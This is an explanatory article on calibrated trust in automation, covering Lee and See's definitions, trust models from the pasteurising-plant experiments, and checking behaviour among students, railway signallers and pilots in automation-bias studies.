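# Calibrated trust in human-machine systems: what it means and how aviation, surgery and nuclear power measured it

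## What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches what the machine can do. Researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with equipment, have used the term since the 1980s. People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review on which most later models of the subject build, describes both cases.

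Aviation, surgery and nuclear power all depend on people who supervise machines. Each field certifies its equipment and separately observes the people who use it. Determining whether any of those observations measures trust in a machine requires fairly precise definitions, because several related things are easy to mistake for trust.

### Trust, reliance and capability

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, which includes both autopilots and alarms. Its capability, which they also call trustworthiness, is how well it performs a given function under given conditions, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Trust is a person's attitude that the machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. An engineer who watches an autopilot on a test bench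 may think highly of it, but this isn't trust in their sense because she has nothing to lose.

Other writers define trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these definitions using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance, which means letting the machine act or decide, as a behaviour. Alarms involve a second behaviour, compliance, which means acting as the alarm directs. An operator relies on an alarm system when they do nothing because no alarm has sounded, and complies with it when they shut a valve because one has.

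How much operators rely on automation does not always reflect how much they trust it. Suppose air traffic control changes a flight's runway late in the approach. The pilot trusts the autopilot to fly the new approach as well as the old one, but reprogramming it would take a minute of attention she can't spare, so she flies by hand. Anyone counting minutes of autopilot use would record low reliance, but would be wrong to infer low trust. Conversely, a control-room operator who doubts an automatic pump controller may leave it running because three other problems are more urgent. Lee and See list time, the effort of engaging the automation, workload and confidence in one's own skill among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, conclude that researchers therefore need separate measures for attitude, intention and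 behaviour.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See credit the idea of calibration partly to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir, who treated it as the correspondence between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Her advice to designers implies that calibration needs upkeep. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises that advice, which is that designers should make the machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, let users adjust their criteria for it, help them decide which functions to hand over, and recalibrate trust where it still doesn't match the machine's capability.

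Lee and See graph calibrated trust with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust in it on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, exceeds it above the line (overtrust), and falls short of it below the line (which they call distrust). "Undertrust" is a clearer word than "distrust", since a person can trust a good machine too little without being suspicious of it.

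Lee and See add two more properties, resolution and specificity, that a single point on that graph doesn't show. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a machine's success rate rises from 50% to 95% but an operator's confidence in it rises only from 80% to 85%, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A pilot whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the autopilot to hold altitude but doubt its ability to land in gusts. High temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including those caused by the surroundings. If it is low, trust lags behind those changes, which Lee and See expect to make reliance unstable.

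What people base their trust on also affects how well it fits. Lee and See name three bases:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far.
- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent.

*Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) illustrates three bases of trust with a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse. Workers may trust it because they think its makers meant it to be safe (purpose), because it seems able to avoid hitting them (performance), or because it has good collision detection (process). People can infer one basis from another, and trust tends to be more robust when it has several bases.

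A new machine usually comes with a clear statement of what it is for but no track record, so early trust often rests on purpose alone, which makes it hard to calibrate. Lucas and colleagues add that people commonly assume an unfamiliar machine is perfect until they see it fail. Their paper extends the model in Lee and See's 2004 review to machines that behave more like coworkers, which the review did not focus on.

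### An autopilot in clear air and in icing

An invented example shows why an overall match is not enough. Suppose an autopilot function succeeds 99% of the time in clear air and 79% of the time in icing. If 80% of flying is in clear air and 20% is in icing, its overall success rate is 0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 79% = 95%. Three pilots have different expectations for the two conditions, but each pilot's expectations average out to the correct 95%.

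| | Clear air (80% of flying) | Icing (20% of flying) | All flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's success rate | 99% | 79% | 95% |
| Pilot A expects | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Pilot B expects | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Pilot C expects | 99% | 79% | 95% |

Pilot A is perfectly calibrated on average, but is 16 points too trusting in icing and 4 points too wary in clear air. The errors cancel only because the error in icing is four times as large and icing is a quarter as common as clear air. In 1,000 uses of the function, A expects 50 failures and 50 occur, but 42 of them occur in icing, where A expects 10.

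Pilot A's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it stays the same when the weather changes what the autopilot can do. Pilot B trusts the autopilot less in icing, but B's trust falls by only 5 points while capability falls by 20, which is poor resolution. Only Pilot C's trust matches the autopilot's capability in both conditions. Any study that compares average trust with average reliability would give all three pilots a perfect score.

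*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point using a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern the user knows, the user can still trust it on the cases it tends to get right. The paper concludes that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can tell those cases from the ones it tends to get wrong.

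A pilot might end up like A by flying mostly in clear air. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should count experience in distinct situations rather than in hours or kilometres, and they draw on an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues. Fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, while they forgot limitations that they never met on the road. The group was small, but the result suggests that pilots may forget a manual's warning about icing after a long run of good weather.

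### Misuse and disuse

The usual terms for poor reliance on automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. They also define abuse, in which managers and designers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people who still work in it. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust can lead to misuse, and undertrust can lead to disuse.

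Calibrated trust and correct reliance are only loosely connected, because whether to rely on a machine also depends on the alternative. Say the pilots in the example can fly the manoeuvre by hand with 90% success in any weather. Pilot C uses the autopilot in clear air and takes over in icing, while Pilot A leaves it on throughout, which is misuse in icing, where the autopilot succeeds 79% of the time. But if hand-flying in icing succeeded only 70% of the time, leaving the autopilot on would be the right choice, and Pilot A would be making it because of mistaken trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces some misuse and disuse to people who do not realise that they can choose between automatic and manual control, or who misjudge how useful one of them is. A pilot could judge the autopilot accurately and still misuse it because she underrates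 her own flying.

Parasuraman and Riley blame much of disuse on false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider how rare the fault is. For example, a fault might be present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and its alarm might catch 99% of faults but also sound on 5% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, the alarm would sound for 99 real faults and 4,995 times for nothing, so only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. An operator who puts little trust in each alarm is therefore well calibrated, but should trust the alarm almost completely when it stays silent, since it misses only one fault in those 100,000 checks. Measuring trust cannot settle whether ignoring the alarm counts as disuse, because that depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with an unnecessary check.

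### Calibrated trust without warrant

Suppose a brochure gives an autopilot's success rates correctly and a pilot believes it. Her trust is calibrated because it matches the autopilot's reliability. But if she would have believed the brochure even if its figures had been false, the match is luck on her part.

She lacks what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust, which is trust caused by the machine's trustworthiness. If the machine's ability to do what the user counts on it to do changed, warranted trust would change too. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. This user will often be right, because well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would stay the same and so would the user's trust.

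Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Jacovi and colleagues note that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated", and Lucas and colleagues treat the two as near-synonyms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes whether trust is warranted from whether it is well matched. It expects warranted trust to be mostly appropriate, but accepts that appropriate trust can be unwarranted. The distinction is worth keeping, and it seems to hold in the other direction too. If a user's trust rises and falls with the machine's quality but is always ten points too high, it is warranted but not calibrated.

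Trust can also be warranted without first-hand experience. Jacovi and colleagues allow it to come from an expert's opinion or from test results, provided that the testing is sound. If the brochure's publisher would have printed lower figures for a worse autopilot, the pilot's trust does depend on the machine, through the publisher. Similarly, whether a pilot is warranted in trusting an autopilot because a regulator approved it depends largely on whether the regulator would have rejected a bad one.

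Jacovi and colleagues turn this definition into a test. Researchers measure the user's trust, change the machine's real quality (by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with something that is always right), then measure trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust is warranted. They add that there is trust to measure only if the user depends on the machine and has something to lose. Users also need time and opportunity to notice the change, so a short experiment may record trust that is slow to adjust as unwarranted. And a shift in the right direction does not show that trust has ended up at the right level.

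### The units problem

The right level of trust is harder to find in most studies than in the autopilot example, where the pilots held their trust as percentages. In most studies, people rate their trust on a scale. A rating of 7 out of 10 and a failure rate of 5% are in different units, so we can't compare them to tell whether 7 is too high. Researchers could instead ask people to forecast how many of the next 100 encounters with icing the autopilot will handle, then compare the answer directly with the machine's record. But a forecast is a belief, and on Lee and See's account beliefs underlie trust but are not the same as trust.

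Beltrão and colleagues recently tried to establish what level of trust a questionnaire score represents. Their questionnaire has nine statements, each answered on a 5-point scale. The average score can be used to compare groups within a study but is hard to interpret on its own. After watching short videos, 711 people answered the questionnaire about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment. Everyone also picked one of seven phrases to describe their trust, from complete trust to complete lack of it, and the researchers used these choices to set cut-offs on the score. They had to merge the seven categories into four because scores in the payment survey did not reliably separate neighbouring phrases. They interpreted the middle-to-upper range as healthy and the very top as possible overtrust. The cut-offs help in comparing surveys, but they only link scores to people's descriptions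 of their own trust, and the study did not compare that trust with how well the two systems recognise faces.

Researchers get round the problem with three kinds of measure. Ratings work well enough for comparisons, such as whether trust fell after a fault, and the first experiments on trust in automation used them in that way. Behaviour is the second kind: how often people hand over control, how often they look at the instruments, whether they check an output before acting on it. An observer can set such behaviour against conditions in which the machine is known to be good or bad. It remains an indirect sign of trust, for the reasons that the late runway change illustrated. (Walker and colleagues also list physiological recordings, such as skin conductance, which raise the same difficulty of interpretation.)

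The third kind is joint performance, the result that person and machine achieve together. It avoids the units problem, because the team's failures and the machine's failures are the same sort of thing, but it doesn't measure trust directly. A pilot whose airline orders hand-flying in icing will get the same results as Pilot C, even with no opinion of the autopilot.

Certification in its simplest form tests the autopilot against a stated requirement, and the resulting 99% and 79% describe the equipment, regardless of who sits in the cockpit. Jacovi and colleagues point out that such an accuracy test can give people grounds for trust but does not itself evaluate trust, since no user takes a risk on the machine during it. Measuring how people work with the autopilot requires putting pilots in a cockpit or simulator with it and recording, as the weather changes, when they let it fly, what they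 check and how the flight turns out. If hand-flying succeeds 90% of the time, the same certified autopilot leads to 50 failures per 1,000 uses with Pilot A and 28 with Pilot C.

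## The pasteurising-plant experiments: the first measurements of trust in automation

Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray began measuring trust in automation in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using a computer simulation of a pasteurising plant. People ran the plant, chose between manual and automatic control, and rated how much they trusted the equipment while the researchers introduced faults. With a simulation, the researchers could control exactly how well the equipment performed and when it failed.

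### The plant and its faults

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant to repeat their experiment. Raw milk enters a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C counts as output. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as they can without letting the vat run dry, which shuts the plant down. They always set the heater's steam by hand, but they can either type in each pump rate or let an automatic controller match the pump to the incoming milk.

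Muir and Moray built errors into both the pump and its display. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump could deliver the requested rate, deliver 10% too much, or vary randomly around the request. The display could likewise be accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. Each operator completed four runs of each of the nine combinations. After every run, they answered nine questions by marking a 100 mm line from "not at all" to "extremely high". One was how much they trusted the pump. Others were about its competence (whether it produced the requested flow), its predictability from moment to moment, its dependability (whether they could count on it to do its job) and their faith that it would cope with future conditions.

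Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment used two pumps and a heater, each with manual and automatic settings. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Pump faults appeared on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one fault lasted a single trial and the other lasted through all the trials on another day. This let Lee and Moray compare how a brief failure and a persistent one affected trust.

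### Trust and perceived competence

Muir and Moray reported two experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

An operator who rates a pump lower because of a harmless error may be undertrusting it, depending on what she is trusting it to do. The error is irrelevant if she only needs the plant to produce enough milk, but it is good evidence against the pump if she needs it to deliver the exact rate she types.

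Distrust also spread within a component. When operators lost trust in one of its functions, they trusted its other functions less, but their trust in an independent component of the same plant did not fall.

Muir and Moray also found that trust correlated strongly with behaviour. Operators used automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more. These results suggested that trust ratings could help predict how operators would divide work between themselves and the machine.

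### An equation for changing trust

Lee and Moray wanted to predict trust from one trial to the next. They began with a regression that used only the current trial's performance, measured as the plant's output divided by its input, and whether a fault had occurred. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, who describe the plant as processing orange juice, point out that this regression had no memory. Lee and Moray's second model added the previous trial:

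T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

- T(t) is trust on the current trial, and φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over.
- P(t) and P(t−1) are the plant's performance on the current and previous trials. A₁ is the weight of current performance, and φ₂ adjusts that weight for the previous trial.
- F(t) and F(t−1) record whether a fault occurred on each of those trials. A₂ and φ₃ weight them in the same way.
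- a(t) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the carry-over term. Suppose a fault lowers trust by two points when it occurs, φ₁ is 0.7, and nothing else changes. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is 2 points below its old level on that trial, 1.4 below on the next, and 0.98 below on the one after. Four trials after the fault, it is still about half a point below. If the fault persists, trust falls another two points on each trial before it has recovered from the previous drop, so the shortfall grows from 2 to 3.4 to 4.4.

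Jieun Lee notes, however, that trust in Lee and Moray's experiment began to recover while the fault persisted, though it did not return to its previous level. The performance terms could explain this. If operators learn to work around a bad pump, output rises and trust rises with it.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum of these things. The model also applies only where researchers can quantify performance and faults, and its performance terms treat gains and losses alike. If a rise in output adds half a point of trust, an equal fall removes half a point.

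People's trust seems to change more when automation fails than when it succeeds. Yang and colleagues found this when they gave 75 people a picture-recognition task with an automated adviser that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

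### Trust minus self-confidence

An operator who chooses between manual and automatic control compares her trust in the machine with her confidence in herself. In his dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) added ratings of operators' confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Moray published a paper with the same title in 1994.

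A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the plant's three automatic controllers. Part of that variation was explained by the bias term, which represents an operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control. A further experiment with different faults replicated the result, and the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

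Gao and Lee later put the comparison into a simpler form, in which an operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. A positive number favours automatic control and a negative one favours manual control. Trust itself follows this equation:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + ε(n)

Here B(n) is what the operator currently believes the automation can do, ε(n) is random variation, and s is the fraction of the gap between old trust and current belief that closes at each step. Self-confidence follows an equation of the same form, based on what the operator believes she can do by hand.

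Suppose an operator's trust is 9, her self-confidence is steady at 7, and s is 0.2. The automation deteriorates, and her belief in its capability immediately falls to 4. Ignoring random variation, her trust falls to 8.0, then 7.2, then 6.6. Her trust doesn't drop below her self-confidence and favour manual control until the third step, even though she has believed since the first that she could do better herself. People can therefore keep using a machine after they have seen that it is failing, because their trust changes slowly.

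Self-confidence also explains why operators sometimes use automation more when it is faulty. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe participants in pasteurising-plant experiments who turned to unreliable automation during faults because they could not manage the plant by hand. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research in which trust and self-confidence together affected whether people used automation, while the automation's accuracy and the task's difficulty did not.

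### Does trust develop in stages?

Muir took her account of how trust grows from a 1985 study of close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna. They proposed that people first trust a partner because the partner's behaviour is predictable, then because the partner seems dependable, and finally out of faith. Muir expected trust in machines to follow the same order. She and Moray found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, dependability later and predictability last.

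Jieun Lee tested this reversed sequence with 12 male students in Japan. Three let the plant crash in the main experiment, which left nine for analysis. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for on its own at four points in the experiment.

| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
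| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After running the plant without planted errors | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor every time, so the results matched neither the sequence Muir expected nor the one she and Moray found. But the ratings overlapped heavily, and nine people are too few to separate them well. The wording may also have favoured dependability, because asking whether someone can count on a pump to do its job is close to asking whether they trust it. The two answers should therefore agree at any stage.

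A later experiment in the same thesis used only engineering students. Dependability again predicted trust best at most points, but faith became the best predictor when participants felt that they understood how the plant worked. Together, the results give little support to the claim that trust develops in fixed stages. The basis of people's trust may depend on the task and on what they know about it. Lee and See's three bases of trust grew partly out of Muir and Moray's dimensions, as *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) explains. This criticism does not apply to them, because they classify reasons for trust and do not require people to acquire them in order.

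Other parts of the original experiment did not replicate either. Responsibility, meaning whether the pump did its job in the plant, predicted trust better than competence did. Errors in the pump's delivery had no clear overall effect on trust. Display errors did have one, with trust averaging 83 out of 100 for an accurate display and 75 for a randomly wrong one. A sign of incompetence can reduce trust only if the operator recognises it, and operators often noticed that something was wrong but couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the pump or the display.

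The largest difference was in behaviour, with operators running the pump automatically 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in the original. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become used to automation since the 1980s, but also that these students found manual control hard and had little confidence in it. Post-experiment interviews support the second explanation, which Gao and Lee's model would also predict. The rebuilt plant may also have differed from the original, because Jieun Lee had limited information about the original plant's settings. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole change to a shift in attitudes between generations.

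### From rating questions to standard scales

The pasteurising-plant researchers wrote questions for their own simulation. Muir and Moray asked about reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility, according to Sheridan's *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019). Lee and Moray told participants that they would "assess the plant's performance" by its predictability, its dependability, and their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this instruction encouraged people to tie their trust to performance. If so, it may have strengthened the link Lee and Moray found between trust and performance.

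Later researchers wanted questions that would suit any machine. The best-known result is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Yang and colleagues gave participants the full scale once, at the end of their experiment. Dekarske and colleagues needed a rating after each of 63 trials, so they used only three statements adapted from the scale: that the participant was familiar with the machine's strategy, that the machine was reliable, and that the participant trusted it.

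The 12 items mix statements of trust with statements of distrust. Researchers commonly reverse the scores on the negative statements and average everything, which assumes that distrust is the absence of trust. Sheridan cites a factor analysis by Lyons and colleagues which suggests that trust and distrust may be separate properties. If they are, a single average hides the difference between a person who agrees with both kinds of statement and a person who disagrees with both, because the two get the same middling score. The statement about familiarity is a different problem because someone can know a machine well and have learned not to trust it. Dekarske and colleagues treated the familiarity statement as a measure of how predictable the machine was, and measured trust with a separate statement.

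The timing of trust measurements also matters. A questionnaire at the end of a session gives the same result for two people whose trust is equal at that moment, even if one person's trust has been rising and the other's falling. Yang and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate their trust after every trial. They found that a wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. The adviser had made the same kind of mistake in either case, so some of the change in trust reflected the outcome rather than the adviser's ability.

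Repeated ratings are also hard to compare between people, because some use the whole scale and others only part of it. Dekarske and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This makes changes in trust easier to model, but it discards the absolute level, which is needed to judge whether trust was too high.

### Counting what operators check

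Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin measured behaviour they could compare with a definite standard. For *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. Students could accept it immediately or first check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the students clicked on it, so the computer could log everything they opened.

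The researchers knew which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. They scored checking as the percentage of those readings that the student opened before accepting or rejecting the aid's advice. If a diagnosis needed four readings and a student opened three, the score was 75%. A score of 100% always means a complete check, unlike a trust rating of 10, which has no fixed meaning. Whether a complete check is worth the effort normally depends on how often the aid is wrong and how serious an error would be. Here students didn't have to judge this, because the researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them always to cross-check it.

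Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. In the longer session, an early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen the early failure checked more throughout the session, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0% for the others. This lasting effect would have been missed if only trust had been measured.

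Seeing the aid fail early also seems to have made students less likely to follow bad advice. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end, 20.4% of those who had not seen it fail before (nine students) accepted it, compared with 4.5% of those who had (two students). The difference was statistically significant despite the small numbers. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. The researchers had expected a run of successes to make people check less, but checking did not decline significantly over two hours, which may be too short a time to show how people behave after years of working with a reliable machine.

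The click log also had a weakness, because students had to open a reading to check it properly, but opening it didn't guarantee that they did. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, including three who reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.

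### Railway signallers at work

Most participants in these experiments were students using a machine that was new to them. Balfe and colleagues studied the same questions in British railway signallers who had each worked with an automatic system for at least five years. That system, Automatic Route Setting (ARS), uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late-running trains get priority. Signallers monitor it and can set a route themselves or block ARS from part of the track, so they rarely face a simple choice between automatic and manual control.

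The researchers observed 21 signallers over 24 sessions of 90 minutes, recording what each was doing every five seconds. The signallers spent an average of 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening. They also rated 19 statements about ARS, from its reliability to how well they understood it. To allow for differences in traffic, the researchers compared each signaller with others on the same workstation, then sorted the signallers into low, medium and high groups for each activity.

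Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they trusted ARS, which fits the link between trust and use found in the laboratory. Muir and Moray had also found that operators watched trusted automation less, and John Lee had found that they checked untrusted automation more often. But signallers who monitored a lot did not differ significantly from those who monitored little on any statement about trust. Monitoring a railway may be part of the job, whatever a signaller thinks of the automation.

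Understanding also mattered more than it had in the laboratory. Operators who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, but they rated its competence no differently from those who intervened more. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems.

The evidence for that is thin. The analysis covered 19 people, and the comparison of low and high intervention had eight in one group and five in the other. Testing 19 statements against three activities makes 57 comparisons, and about three of those would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers found nine, but one person's answers to similar statements tend to be correlated, so the nine are not independent. Intervention was also an unstable measure of any one signaller, because one man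 intervened at very different rates in two sessions on the same workstation, although trains were running smoothly both times.

Another possible reason competence did not separate the groups is that the signallers all agreed ARS performed well in normal running, and they rated it poorly during disruption. A shared rating cannot explain why some people intervene more than others, even if competence matters to all of them. The pattern also suggests that their trust depended on the situation, as well-calibrated trust should, but Balfe and colleagues did not compare the signallers' judgements with a record of how well ARS performed in each condition.

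## Pilots and automated cockpits: measuring whether crews check the machine

Airliners have computers that monitor the engines, fuel and flight path and alert the crew to problems. Pilots can usually check an alert against gauges and other cockpit indications. In the 1990s, NASA sponsored a series of experiments by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues on whether people make such checks. The researchers used the term automation bias for relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other information.

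Automation bias can cause errors of omission, a form of misplaced reliance in which someone misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it. It can also cause errors of commission, a form of misplaced compliance in which someone follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Researchers can count both kinds of error without asking anyone how much they trust the machine.

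### Students with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to track a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

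The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers counted an omission error only if a student did nothing, since any response, even a wrong one, showed that the student had noticed the event. They counted a commission error if the student followed a wrong instruction from the aid.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
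|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(Skitka's discussion gives the aided students an accuracy of 65% on the unannounced events, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) also reports a miss rate of 41%.)

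Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. The unaided students almost never missed the six unannounced events, so the events weren't especially hard to spot. The aid seems to have made the students who had it stop looking for them.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it was wrong on about a fifth of events. This calculation weights all errors equally, but in a real cockpit a single missed warning could outweigh many small gains.

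The students' opinions of the aid make these errors harder to explain as simple overtrust. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was 81%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. These estimates suggest that they trusted the aid too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. They gave the estimates after the flights, when they may have noticed some of the failures, so they could have thought more highly of the aid while using it.

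Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. The evidence on perceived reliability is less clear. Skitka's table shows fewer errors among students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions, as we would expect if doubt makes people check. But she concludes in the text that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The table fits better with her other results, since students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors.

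### Did people fail to look, or ignore what they saw?

A person might follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario about a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. Across 18 versions of the problem, students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down.

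The students showed no overall preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), they averaged 0.01, and they generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at other information, rather than because they discount it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the students were shown both readings and their reliability. The experiment shows that people can weigh the two sources sensibly when they have nothing else to do, but a pilot has to find the second source while flying the aircraft.

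Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, suggest that some commission errors may have little to do with automation. In each, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing. Students deciding whether to shut down the reactor favoured the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when they indicated one (−0.38). The wrong instructions in the flight experiments were usually to act, so some students may have followed them because they preferred to do something.

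### The false engine-fire warning

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues moved from studying students to studying professional pilots of aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits. The pilots flew simulated routes between Los Angeles and San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the simulation, the engine-alerting system gave a false fire warning. Aviation Today reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indications of an engine fire, none of which would have supported the warning.

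Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other evidence it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that, when explaining their decisions, pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Some who knew the right procedure may therefore have believed that they had followed it and confirmed the fire. Some students in the Berlin life-support experiment misremembered readings in a similar way. An interview would have missed this error, because the pilot would have sincerely described a check that never happened.

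A pilot might also reasonably shut down an engine on a fire warning that is only probably true, because unnecessarily shutting down one of four engines is usually much less serious than ignoring a real fire. This is a better argument for acting quickly than for not checking, since the other indications were available in the cockpit. The pilots' answers also implied that they considered the shutdown the riskier choice.

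The equipment seems to affect how often crews shut down an engine. In another study that Aviation Today describes, 25% of pilots using paper checklists did so, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

### A second crew member

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person also catches the automation's mistakes by giving a shorter version of the flight task to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the displays and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

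Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same one only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, an improvement that large would probably have shown up, so the two students were evidently not checking independently. They may have relied on each other or on the aid to do the monitoring.

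The multiplication problems may have contributed, and the students had no training in working as a crew. NASA also found automation bias among professional pilots flying in pairs, but its simulation had no solo pilots for comparison. So these experiments don't measure how much a trained second pilot helps. They do show that adding a person is not enough if both wait for the same computer to alert them.

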